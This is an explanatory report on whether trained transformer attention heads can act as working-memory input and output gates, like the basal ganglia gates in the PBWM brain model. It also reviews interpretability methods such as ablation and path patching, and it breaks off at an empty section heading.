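# Can Transformer Attention Heads Act as Input and Output Gates for Working Memory?

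## What do gating and attention mean here?

Working memory is the small set of items that a person or system keeps available and updates while doing a task. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (Kessler and Verschooren, 2025) puts the limit in people at only around three or four items. Because the limit is so low, something has to control what goes in and what comes out. In an influential family of brain theories, the basal ganglia do this by operating gates on the prefrontal cortex. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, has no such gates built in. The question is whether training can produce something in it that does the same job.

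The answer to this report's question is a qualified yes. A group at Brown University trained very small transformers on a working-memory task. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* that a model had learned gate-like behaviour. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper under the same title, added experiments on when that behaviour appears. The division of labour they found is between the keys and the queries, two kinds of vector inside the model's attention heads, rather than between one head that stores and another that reads. They always intervened on both heads of a layer together, so the results leave open whether the two heads do different jobs. The evidence for full-size language models is partial. Researchers have found pieces of a similar mechanism, along with some instructive failures.

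### Gates and roles

Soni and colleagues give the example of a guest at a party who meets several people and later wants to address one of them by name. Input gating controls whether an item enters memory, and under which role. The guest stores the name of the woman in front of him, ties it to her face, and ignores a name from the next conversation. Output gating controls which stored item guides the next decision. When he turns to speak to her, her name should come to mind, and the other names he has learned should not, even though they are still in memory.

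In this example, the face is a role and the name is the item that fills it. A memory is role-addressable when it stores and retrieves items by their role rather than their content. If two guests are both named Anna, you can't tell from the name alone which guest it belongs to. Psychologists call the link between an item and its role "binding".

Some acts of remembering seem not to need a gate. Kessler and Verschooren describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a key to identify a letter, X or O, in a red or blue frame, and occasionally had to recall the letter from the latest red frame. When there was only one frame position, they responded faster to letters they had to store than to those they did not. When there were two positions, left and right, each with its own letter to remember, they responded more slowly to the letters they had to store. The researchers propose that attending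 to a lone item is enough to bring it into memory, while changing the binding between an item and its context takes a slower, gated process. Response times are indirect evidence, but they suggest that a task meant to need gates should have at least two roles.

### The reference-back-2 task

Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, designed such a task for human participants. On each trial, a person sees a letter (X or O) or a symbol (% or #) in a coloured frame and says whether it matches the reference, which is the last item of the same category that appeared in the updating colour, for instance red. If the current frame is also red, the new item becomes the reference for its category, but if it is blue, the old reference stays. Letters and symbols are the two roles, and the person has to remember one item for each.

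Traylor and colleagues turned this into text that a transformer can process. Each trial gives an instruction (Store or Ignore), a register (Reg0 or Reg1) and a symbol such as Sym5. A register is a named role that holds one symbol at a time. The subject, human or model, first answers whether the new symbol matches the one already in the register. The instruction takes effect only after that answer, although it comes first in the text. Store replaces the old symbol with the new one, and Ignore leaves the register unchanged. The following four trials come from their paper, with Sym4 in Reg0 and Sym3 in Reg1 at the start.

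| Trial | Input | Symbol in that register | Answer | Reg0 and Reg1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store Reg0 Sym5 | Sym4 | different | Sym5, Sym3 |
| 2 | Store Reg1 Sym3 | Sym3 | same | Sym5, Sym3 |
| 3 | Ignore Reg1 Sym4 | Sym3 | different | Sym5, Sym3 |
| 4 | Ignore Reg0 Sym5 | Sym5 | same | Sym5, Sym3 |

Changing one trial at a time shows what each gate does. If trial 1 were Ignore instead of Store, input gating would differ. Reg0 would still hold Sym4 when trial 4 arrives, so the correct answer there would be "different", even though trial 4 itself is unchanged. If trial 1 remains Store but trial 4 refers to Reg1, only output gating differs. Memory holds the same contents as in the original sequence, but the comparison must now use Sym3, and the answer is again "different".

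An Ignore trial still requires a comparison, so a subject cannot skip it. Both registers draw on the same pool of symbols, so a symbol alone doesn't indicate its register. Each sequence in the text version contains ten same-or-different judgements. Traylor and colleagues tested how accurate simple shortcuts would be. Always answering "different" gives 66% accuracy, because it is right about twice as often as "same". The best shortcut they tried reached 80% by answering "same" whenever another Store trial in the sequence had the same register and symbol. This rule fails, for example, when a later Store has replaced a register's contents, because the correct answer depends on what the register currently holds.

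### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in this task, single units such as Store and Reg1. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) gives a compact account of this process. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. At the position of Sym5 in trial 1, it starts with information about that symbol and its place in the sequence. After a layer or two, it may also contain the information that the symbol came with Store and Reg0.

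A layer usually uses attention to bring in information from other positions, then a feedforward step to transform each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. In the reference-back-2 task, the relevant prediction is made at the current trial's symbol, where the next token should be "same" or "different". A mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones, so the model cannot read the answer before predicting it. The Brown group left the feedforward step out of its small models, which makes attention easier to study.

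### What an attention head computes

Attention within a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head lets a position gather information from itself and earlier positions, and each has its own learned matrices. The formula goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper in which Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

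$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

It then compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

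The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. The middle expression is the softmax function, which makes every weight $\alpha_{ij}$ positive and the weights sum to one. Its index $m$ runs over all the positions that position $i$ can attend to. The layer multiplies the output $y_i$ by one more learned matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

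Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first receives a weight of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11. If the first score rises to 5, its weight becomes 0.99. The weights never reach exactly zero, so a gate that attention forms in this way can shut a position out almost completely but not entirely.

Queries and keys together determine which positions a head attends to, and the values, with $W_O$, determine what it copies from them. Qin and colleagues treat this separation as the characteristic feature of a key-value memory. It also suggests that gates might form in the keys and queries. A key comes from the position that holds an item and controls whether later positions can retrieve it, which resembles input gating. Output gating is closer to the role of the query, which controls which item is retrieved at the position where it is used.

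One layer could hardly do this for the reference-back-2 task. In the first layer, the key at a symbol's position depends only on the symbol and its place in the sequence, because no head has yet brought in the instruction or the register. A second layer removes that limit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that a later head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier heads. When that output enters the later head's keys (K-composition), it changes how a position responds to incoming queries. In the queries (Q-composition), it changes what the head attends to, and in the values (V-composition), it changes what the head moves. A first-layer head can therefore write "Store, Reg0" into the stream at a symbol's position, and a second-layer key can reflect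 it.

### The key-value cache

A language model generates text one token at a time. It stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them when later positions attend to them. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes this cache as a memory to which the model appends new pairs as it generates text, with each head as a separate channel. In this interpretation of the architecture, a key can encode a role, such as the subject of a sentence, and its value can encode whatever fills that role. Only experiments can show whether a particular model uses its keys this way.

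Unlike a register, the cache keeps old entries when new ones are added. When a second Store trial assigns a new symbol to Reg0, the keys and values of the first trial remain, so the model has to give the newer entry more weight. A transformer also cannot keep an item out of the cache. On an Ignore trial, it can at most give the symbol a key that later queries match poorly. Input gating in a transformer would therefore have to mean controlling whether later queries can find an item.

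### Why the question is open

A standard transformer has no component that its designers meant as a memory gate. The word "gate" can mislead here, because engineers use it for many parts of many networks. Older recurrent networks known as LSTMs have multiplicative gates on their memory, and the feedforward step in many current language models contains a gating function as well, though it works on one position at a time and cannot select among earlier items. Some recent models do add a gate to attention itself. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a gate on every head:

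$$g_i = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x_i), \qquad \text{gated output} = g_i\, y_i$$

Here $w_{\text{gate}}$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current input and scales the head's whole output at that position, so it can reduce that output or nearly turn it off. Queries and keys, not the gate, still select between Reg0 and Reg1, so even in this model a role-addressable gate would have to come from training.

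The second reason for doubt is that a transformer can draw on everything in its context, so it may have no use for gates in a sequence of ten trials. Soni and colleagues argue that gates would still be useful, because the difficulty of working memory lies largely in learning to store each item under the right role and retrieve it from there. A transformer would face that difficulty even with unlimited storage. But it might also fit its training data with shortcuts and never learn a gate, so the hypothesis needs a test.

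Failures in trained language models give some support to the idea that storage is only part of the problem. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, in which the model judges whether the current letter matches the one N positions earlier. Their median sensitivity, which is 0 at chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4, although every letter was still in the context. On most missed matches, the heads that mattered for the task were attending to the right place, and the error arose in how the model used the information. On storage, Qin and colleagues found that a small set of key-value pairs in large language models links names to their roles in a family tree or a similar structure, and that editing those pairs changes the model's answers in predictable ways. Neither study instructed the models to store some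 items and ignore others, so neither directly tests input gating.

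## How is working memory thought to be gated in the brain?

Working memory has to take in new information quickly, but it also has to protect what it already holds. These demands conflict because if new items can enter easily, so can distractions. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006) conclude in *Banishing the homunculus* that the brain needs a gate, a mechanism that opens to let incoming information update memory and closes to keep the contents unchanged.

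An influential theory of this gating is the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM), which O'Reilly and Frank presented in *Making working memory work* (2006). PBWM is a simulated neural network whose parts correspond to brain areas, and it learns what to remember by trial and error. Earlier theories often left that choice to a "central executive", which explained little because it amounted to a homunculus, a small person inside the head who already knew what mattered.

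### Stripes, gates and dopamine

In PBWM, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, stores the items in working memory. Its neurons form small clusters, called stripes, with dense connections within each stripe and few between stripes. Each stripe acts as one memory address and holds an item by staying active after the stimulus has gone. Its neurons keep exciting one another, and currents within the cells help sustain the activity. Hazy and colleagues estimate that humans may have as many as 20,000 stripes. Because the stripes are largely isolated, one can change while the others keep their contents.

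The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that also help to select movements, operate a gate for each stripe. They do this indirectly, by holding or releasing a brake:

1. By default, an output area of the basal ganglia inhibits the thalamus, a hub that exchanges signals with the cortex. This is the brake, and while it is on, the gate is closed.
2. A new item briefly activates neurons in the prefrontal cortex whether or not a gate opens. Meanwhile, the striatum, the input area of the basal ganglia, receives signals about the current input and about what the prefrontal cortex already holds.
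3. Each stripe has its own "Go" and "NoGo" neurons in the striatum. If Go activity is stronger, it inhibits the output area and so takes the brake off the thalamus. The thalamus and the stripe then excite each other, which switches the stripe into holding the new item.
4. If NoGo activity is stronger, the brake stays on. The new item fades, and the stripe keeps its old one.

The basal ganglia determine when and where the brain stores an item, while the cortex represents the item itself. The signal that opens a gate contains no information about what the item is.

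Dopamine trains the gates. When an action brings more reward than expected, dopamine neurons fire in a burst, and when it brings less, their firing dips. If $r$ is the actual reward and $V$ the expected one, the dopamine signal follows the difference, which psychologists call the reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r - V$$

A dopamine burst strengthens the Go connections behind recent gating decisions, and a dip strengthens the NoGo connections. Over many trials, the network learns a gating policy, which is a tendency to store certain things in certain stripes and read them out on certain cues.

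Learning such a policy is hard because the reward for storing something comes only later. Hazy and colleagues illustrate this with the 1-2-AX task, in which a person watches a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and after a 2, it is a B followed by a Y. Storing the 1 brings no reward until several items later, when the A and the X appear. In the model, the dopamine burst gradually shifts from the reward to the cue that predicts it, so it arrives when the gate must open. Learning also requires identifying which of the network's many stripes contributed to the success. Researchers call the task of tracing an outcome back to the decisions behind it "credit assignment".

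### The gate as an equation

A short equation captures the logic, though PBWM itself simulates neurons in far more detail. Let $x$ be the incoming item and $m_k$ the item in stripe $k$. Each stripe has an input gate $g_k$ and an output gate $o_k$, both between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The new contents of the stripe and the readout $r$ that guides the decision are

$$m_k^{\text{new}} = g_k\,x + (1-g_k)\,m_k^{\text{old}}, \qquad r = \sum_k o_k\, m_k^{\text{old}}$$

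The readout uses the old contents because, in the reference-back-2 task, the answer comes before the update. Suppose stripe 0 serves Reg0 and holds Sym4, while stripe 1 serves Reg1 and holds Sym3. On the trial "Store Reg0 Sym5", only the output gate of stripe 0 opens, so the readout is Sym4 and the answer is "different". Then the input gate of stripe 0 opens as well:

$$m_0 = 1 \cdot \text{Sym5} + 0 \cdot \text{Sym4} = \text{Sym5}, \qquad m_1 = 0 \cdot \text{Sym5} + 1 \cdot \text{Sym3} = \text{Sym3}$$

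The next trial is "Ignore Reg1 Sym4". The output gate of stripe 1 opens, the readout is Sym3, and the answer is again "different". Both input gates stay closed, so memory still holds Sym5 and Sym3.

The model needs two kinds of gate because, in this second trial, it has to read from stripe 1 without writing to it. If one gate did both jobs, reading Reg1 would also replace Sym3 with Sym4. The equation also allows a gate to open only partly. With $g_0 = 0.9$ on the Store trial, stripe 0 would hold a mixture of 90% Sym5 and 10% Sym4, and the trace of the old symbol could affect later comparisons.

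### Binding a symbol to any role

If the network uses a stripe only for Reg0, whatever that stripe holds is bound to Reg0. But each stripe has to learn separately to represent every item it might hold. Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, give the example of a network that was never trained on a sentence with "girl" as the agent. Its neurons for the agent role have not learned to represent that word, even if the network has learned it well in other roles.

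Their solution resembles a pointer in computer science. Some stripes hold words, while others stand for roles, such as agent, and contain only the address of the stripe that holds the word for that role. When the network has to name the agent, the agent stripe triggers the output gate at that address, which releases the word.

Kriete and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of PBWM with a simple recurrent network, an older design without gates. They used three-word sentences with an agent, a verb and a patient (the one acted upon), and any of ten words could fill any role. The networks trained on 200 of the 1,000 possible sentences. In one test, all the words had appeared in all the roles, and only their combinations were new. Another test used pairs of words that had never shared a sentence in training. The hardest test put words into a role they had never filled.

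| Network | New combinations | Words never seen together | Words in a new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | poor | poor | poor |
| PBWM with input gates only | good | poor | poor |
| PBWM with input and output gates | good | good | poor |
| PBWM with pointers as well | good | good | good |

The middle column shows another reason for an output gate. Without one, all the words in memory influence the response at once, so the network learns accidental patterns, such as "knife" never occurring with "tire". The gate lets only the relevant word reach the response, so those patterns do less harm.

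The pointers work only for addresses the network has already used, and they cannot refer to further pointers at arbitrary depth. The researchers told the network the role of each word and built the pathway between the two sets of stripes in advance. The simulation therefore shows that a suitable architecture can learn flexible binding, but it does not show that gates alone produce it. In a related 2012 model, Frank and Badre found that networks improved rapidly on a task with nested rules once their gating policy matched the task's structure.

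### Evidence from people

The evidence is best for input gating. In 2008, McNab and Klingberg scanned people after a cue told them whether they would have to ignore some items in the coming display. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia preceded the filtering, and people with more of this activity stored fewer irrelevant items and tended to have a larger working memory. Imaging alone cannot show that these areas are necessary, so in 2010 Baier and colleagues compared stroke patients with damage to different brain areas. Damage to the left basal ganglia let irrelevant items into memory, while damage to the right prefrontal cortex made it hard to hold more than a few items. This matches PBWM's prediction that the basal ganglia act as the gate and the prefrontal cortex as the store. The review *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* cites both studies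 for the view that the basal ganglia select what enters memory, often by filtering.

Chatham, Frank and Badre studied output gating in 2014 with brain imaging and a task in which a context cue determined which item mattered. When the cue came last, people had to select among items already in memory. In that condition, the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active and the frontal cortex and striatum were more strongly coupled. This fits an output gate, but the evidence is correlational, and there is no lesion result here to match that of Baier and colleagues.

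Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank studied both gates and a third, which selects the motor response, in one experiment. Their 30 participants responded more slowly when the demand on any of the three changed between trials, such as from updating to maintaining or from letters to symbols. When two demands changed together, the delay was shorter than the sum of the separate delays, which suggests that the gates operate partly in parallel. EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, showed a distinct signal for each gate, and these signals overlapped in time. The researchers could also decode the relevant item's category from the EEG when the output gate had to switch. However, psychologists have explained similar delays as the time needed to shift attention between items, and scalp recordings cannot show that the basal ganglia caused these signals.

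Hazy and colleagues also describe evidence for dopamine's role from a then-unpublished experiment. Young adults took a low dose of haloperidol, which increases dopamine release at that dose. The drug made them better at updating relevant letters but worse at ignoring those letters when they later became distractors, as would be expected if dopamine had strengthened the Go connections for those letters.

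If the striatum opens the gate, as the PBWM model proposes, its activity should increase when people switch from maintaining to updating. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* tested this using the original, simpler reference-back task and a powerful scanner suited to small, deep structures. It reports no such increase, and its analysis favours the absence of any basal ganglia involvement in gate opening. An earlier study had found the opposite. The researchers note that the comparison between trial types does not fully capture the gating mechanism in PBWM, so this is evidence against a simple reading of the model, but not against gating in general. The result agrees in part with a rival theory in which dopamine acts directly on the prefrontal cortex without the basal ganglia.

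### Why capacity may be a learning problem

If the brain has thousands of stripes, a shortage of them probably doesn't explain why working memory holds so few items. Todd, Niv and Cohen argued in 2009 that learning to use working memory is difficult. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank propose that this difficulty helps set the limit, because more addresses make a good gating policy harder to find.

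Soni and Frank trained PBWM networks on a task that presented up to four coloured bars one after another, each with its own orientation. The network later had to report the colour that went with a given orientation, so the orientation was the role and the colour was the item. Some networks could also "chunk", merging a new colour with a similar one in memory and storing the blend in a single stripe. A blend is less precise than the original colours but frees a stripe for something else. For each condition, Soni and Frank averaged results across at least 80 networks, each trained for 50,000 trials.

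With two stripes and two items, networks with and without chunking performed about equally well. With three or four items, the chunking networks guessed less often. The networks without chunking left stripes empty on more trials, even though they had more to remember, which Soni and Frank compare to "giving up". They learned to do this because they had to guess when the probe concerned an item that was not in memory, and the resulting dopamine dip weakened the gating decisions that came before it. Some of those decisions would have led to a correct answer with a different probe.

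Adding stripes did not solve the problem. With four items and four stripes, chunking networks still did better than networks without chunking. The researchers then compared eight-stripe networks that could not chunk with chunking networks that had only two stripes. The larger networks guessed slightly less, but their answers were less precise. During recall they opened the output gates of 2.53 stripes on average, compared with 1.08 in the two-stripe networks, so their answers often mixed the right colour with another. A mixture close enough to the right colour still earned a reward, which reinforced the wrong gates along with the right one. This comparison leaves out trials without a response, about 12% of the total for the eight-stripe networks and 24% for the two-stripe ones. It therefore shows that six more stripes help much less than one would expect, but not that two stripes are better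 overall.

Soni and Frank also consider a network that opens its gates at random. With $n$ stripes and $N$ items, the first item survives if none of the $N-1$ later items goes into its stripe, and the network must then read from that stripe. The chance of both is

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{N-1}$$

For four items, this gives about 6% with two stripes, 11% with four and 8% with eight. More stripes make overwriting less likely but make the right readout harder to find by chance. By this measure, eight stripes are no worse than two, so bad luck early in training cannot explain why the larger networks had trouble. Credit spreading to the wrong gates seems to matter more.

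Soni and Frank call their account of capacity "provocative if somewhat speculative". Their networks start from random connections and receive no instructions, whereas people come to such a task with years of practice and usually understand it at once. Interference between similar items could also limit capacity. The simulations do show that a system that has to learn its gates can remember poorly even when it has unused storage.

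### Other accounts of storage

In PBWM, neurons hold an item by continuing to fire. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed in 2008 that brief changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, could hold the item instead. The neurons could then stop firing, and a later input could bring the item back. Some experiments support this. Rose and colleagues found in 2016 that a magnetic pulse to the brain made hidden memories easier to decode from brain recordings, and Wolff and colleagues found the same in 2017 with a brief visual stimulus. Both forms of storage may coexist, with continued firing holding the item a person is attending to and synaptic changes holding the others.

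Silent storage would still need gates to control which items leave a trace and which trace becomes active again. But its output gate would reactivate an item instead of releasing one that is already active.

Researchers also disagree about whether the basal ganglia do more than open gates. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* contrasts PBWM with models in which signals circulating between the cortex and the basal ganglia help maintain an item in memory. PBWM predicts brief activity in the Go pathway when an item enters memory, while the other models predict activity throughout the delay. Some neurons in the striatum do stay active during delays, but an imaging study found part of the striatum more active when people manipulated the contents of memory than when they only held them. The gating system may also extend further into the cortex. *A rapid theta network mechanism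 for flexible information encoding* investigated this possibility with electrodes inside the skull.

A gate may not need its own component. Strock, Hinaut and Rougier (2019), in *A Robust Model of Gated Working Memory*, trained a network of randomly connected units, without a dedicated gate, to store a value on cue and hold it until the next cue. The hypothesis about transformers likewise requires a network to learn gating with general-purpose parts.

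### Properties for judging a likeness

Since the biology remains in dispute, a comparison with another system should rest on what the gates accomplish rather than on how neurons accomplish it. Six properties matter most:

- Selective storage: the system stores relevant items and keeps irrelevant ones from affecting later decisions, even when the items themselves look alike.
- Storage by role: any item can fill any role, and the system can find it again by that role.
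- Selective readout: one stored item guides the current decision while the others remain available for later.
- Separability of the two gates: a change in what the system stores leaves its choice of role at readout intact, and a change in that choice leaves the stored items intact.
- Protection of stored items: later input does not alter an item unless the input gate opens for its role.
- Learning from task demands: the policy for opening and closing the gates comes from experience with the task, and a task with different demands produces a different policy.

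## How do researchers find out what an attention head does?

The claim that a head acts as a gate is causal, because it implies that the model would have answered differently if the gate had been closed. Methods for studying heads differ in how far they can support such a claim. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks five possible conclusions. The weakest is that a head's activity correlates with the task. The next three, in increasing strength, are that the activity contains some piece of information, that intervening on the head changes the output, and that the head's contribution is specific to one task. The strongest is an account of what the head computes.

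### Attention patterns

The simplest method is to run the model on many inputs and record how much weight each position gives to every other. If a head at the current symbol puts most of its weight on the last symbol stored in the same register, it looks like a readout mechanism. But the weights only show where the head gets its information. The model may barely use that information, or may also get it from another head.

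Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects in GPT-2 small, an older language model with 144 heads. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced the heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, "bed". They measured which noun the model treated as the subject, on a scale from 0 (the wrong noun) to 1 (the right one). The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the right noun. By this measure, changing these heads did not have a reliably larger effect than changing four random ones. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect. The heads seem to have some influence on how the model processes the sentence, but they don't control it.

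*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a transformer for tabular data. Two first-layer heads had equally concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect while removing the other had almost none. An attention pattern is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but testing them requires intervening on the head and comparing it with other heads.

### Linear probes

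A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's recorded activity. To find out whether the residual stream at a symbol's position contains the instruction, they would record the vector $x$ at many such positions and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b) \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for Store} \\ 0 & \text{for Ignore} \end{cases}$$

Researchers would then measure the probe's accuracy on new sequences, without changing the model. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a later layer could easily read. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model might hold the information in a form that a linear probe misses.

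Even a perfect probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Timkey and Linzen cite several earlier studies for this point, and Gong found a gap in N-back experiments between what probes could decode and what the models answered. Researchers can test whether the model uses the decoded information by changing it inside the model and checking whether the answer changes with it.

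### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the output gets. Researchers replace the contribution with zeros, the component's average activity over many inputs, or its activity on a different input, which is known as resampling. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified than zero, since zero has no special meaning for a trained network.

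The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons in the feedforward layers of a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activity with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons produced nearly the same signal for every question. The model depended on that signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about the particular question. Researchers could mistake a head for a gate in the same way if later layers only need its usual output to work normally.

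Mistakes in the code can be just as misleading. A transformer layer uses the matrix $W_O$ to mix the outputs of its heads, so an ablation has to act on a head before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the mixed output instead, which removes contributions from all the heads. When GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated list of words, the correct and incorrect methods ranked the heads in almost unrelated orders, with no head in both top fives.

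The measure of performance matters too. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these word lists right, so a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. On simple sums, the model scored 0%, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

### Backup heads

An ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. The best-known example involves the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token. The preference survives because eight other heads,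 called backup heads, make up for most of the loss. Removing the three main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

Their remedy is to ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the main heads} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with them}$$

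A backup head $u$ has a high score because it matters much more once the main heads are removed. The researchers measured how well ranking heads by this score separated the eight known backups from other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking reached 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed three other heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the ranking reached only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

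Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are "counterweights", which already oppose the main component in the intact model. Removing that component also removes the input that drives the opposition. To test this, they varied a component's signal gradually while four language models judged statements true or false. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value and −1 for the value it would have on the opposite statement, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

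$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. A switch would have produced a flat section followed by a jump. The researchers tested 81 later components, of which 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers had picked components already linked to words for truth and falsity. On either account, a small effect after an ablation doesn't prove that the head was doing nothing.

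### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. Vig et al. and Geiger et al. were using versions of it by 2020. Its advantage over ablation is that researchers can choose what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and about a landmark's location, so a patch between them affects components that process the landmark's identity, but not those that handle the language or the type of fact.

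The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Researchers call one input clean and the other corrupted. Copying a head's corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether its clean activity was necessary for the answer, while copying its clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer. If a model needs both of two heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not repair it. If either head is enough, as with a backup, corrupting one has no effect, while restoring one repairs the answer. Testing in both directions can therefore reveal backups that a single test would miss.

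Patching can detect only what differs between the inputs. If a researcher changes Store to Ignore and leaves the register unchanged, components that represent only the register will appear to do nothing. The results can also depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch can affect every later component that reads the altered activity. Path patching restricts the change to one route. It comes from work by Wang and colleagues in 2022 and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2023. The four-trial sequence from the reference-back-2 task shows how it works. Trial 1 stores Sym5 in Reg0, and trial 4 tests whether Reg0 holds Sym5.

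1. **Clean run:** Run the model on the original sequence and save its activity. The correct answer on trial 4 is "same".
2. **Corrupted run:** Change Store to Ignore in trial 1, run the model again and save its activity. The correct answer on trial 4 is now "different".
3. **Sender:** Choose the component that will supply the corrupted activity. Here it is the first-layer heads at the position of Sym5 in trial 1.
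4. **Receiver:** Choose the component that will receive it. Here it is the second-layer heads, and only when they compute their keys for that position. All other components at that stage keep their clean inputs.
5. **Recomputation:** Let the second-layer heads compute their attention with the altered keys, and then compute everything that follows.
6. **Comparison of answers:** Compare the new answer on trial 4 with the answers from the first two runs. If it changes to "different", this route alone can carry the effect of the instruction.

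To measure how far the answer has moved, let $D$ be the logit for "same" minus the logit for "different". The normalised score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{clean}}}{D_{\text{corrupted}} - D_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the input itself. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | Logit for "same" | Logit for "different" | $D$ | Score |
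|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 | 1 |
| Only the keys patched | 2.0 | 4.3 | −2.3 | 0.90 |
| Only the queries patched | 5.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.03 |
| Only the values patched | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.10 |

For the keys, the calculation is $(-2.3 - 4.0)/(-3.0 - 4.0) = 0.90$. The answer changes when $D$ falls below zero, which in this example requires a score above 0.57. Soni and colleagues use gating subtask accuracy, the share of inputs on which the answer changes in the way expected of a gate. This measure is easy to interpret but does not distinguish a narrow change from a decisive one.

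### Keys, queries and values

Patching keys, queries and values separately makes a claim about gates testable, because keys affect whether the model can find an item, queries affect what it searches for, and values affect what it copies. If the keys form the input gate, changing Store to Ignore should affect the output mainly through the keys, as it does in the invented example.

A model could instead filter out ignored symbols by attending to them as much as to stored ones but giving them values that add nothing useful. Patching the values would then have the large effect. The changed instruction could even act through the query, because first-layer heads at trial 4 can look back at trial 1.

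A different minimal pair tests output gating. If trial 4 refers to Reg1 instead of Reg0, the model should retrieve a different item, and patching only the query at trial 4 should produce the answer for Reg1. The keys of earlier trials cannot cause this change, because the model computes them without access to later tokens. A third pair changes the symbol stored in trial 1. If the keys represent only whether an item is available and under which role, patching them should have little effect here, while patching the value should change the result of the comparison.

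### Interventions on a subspace

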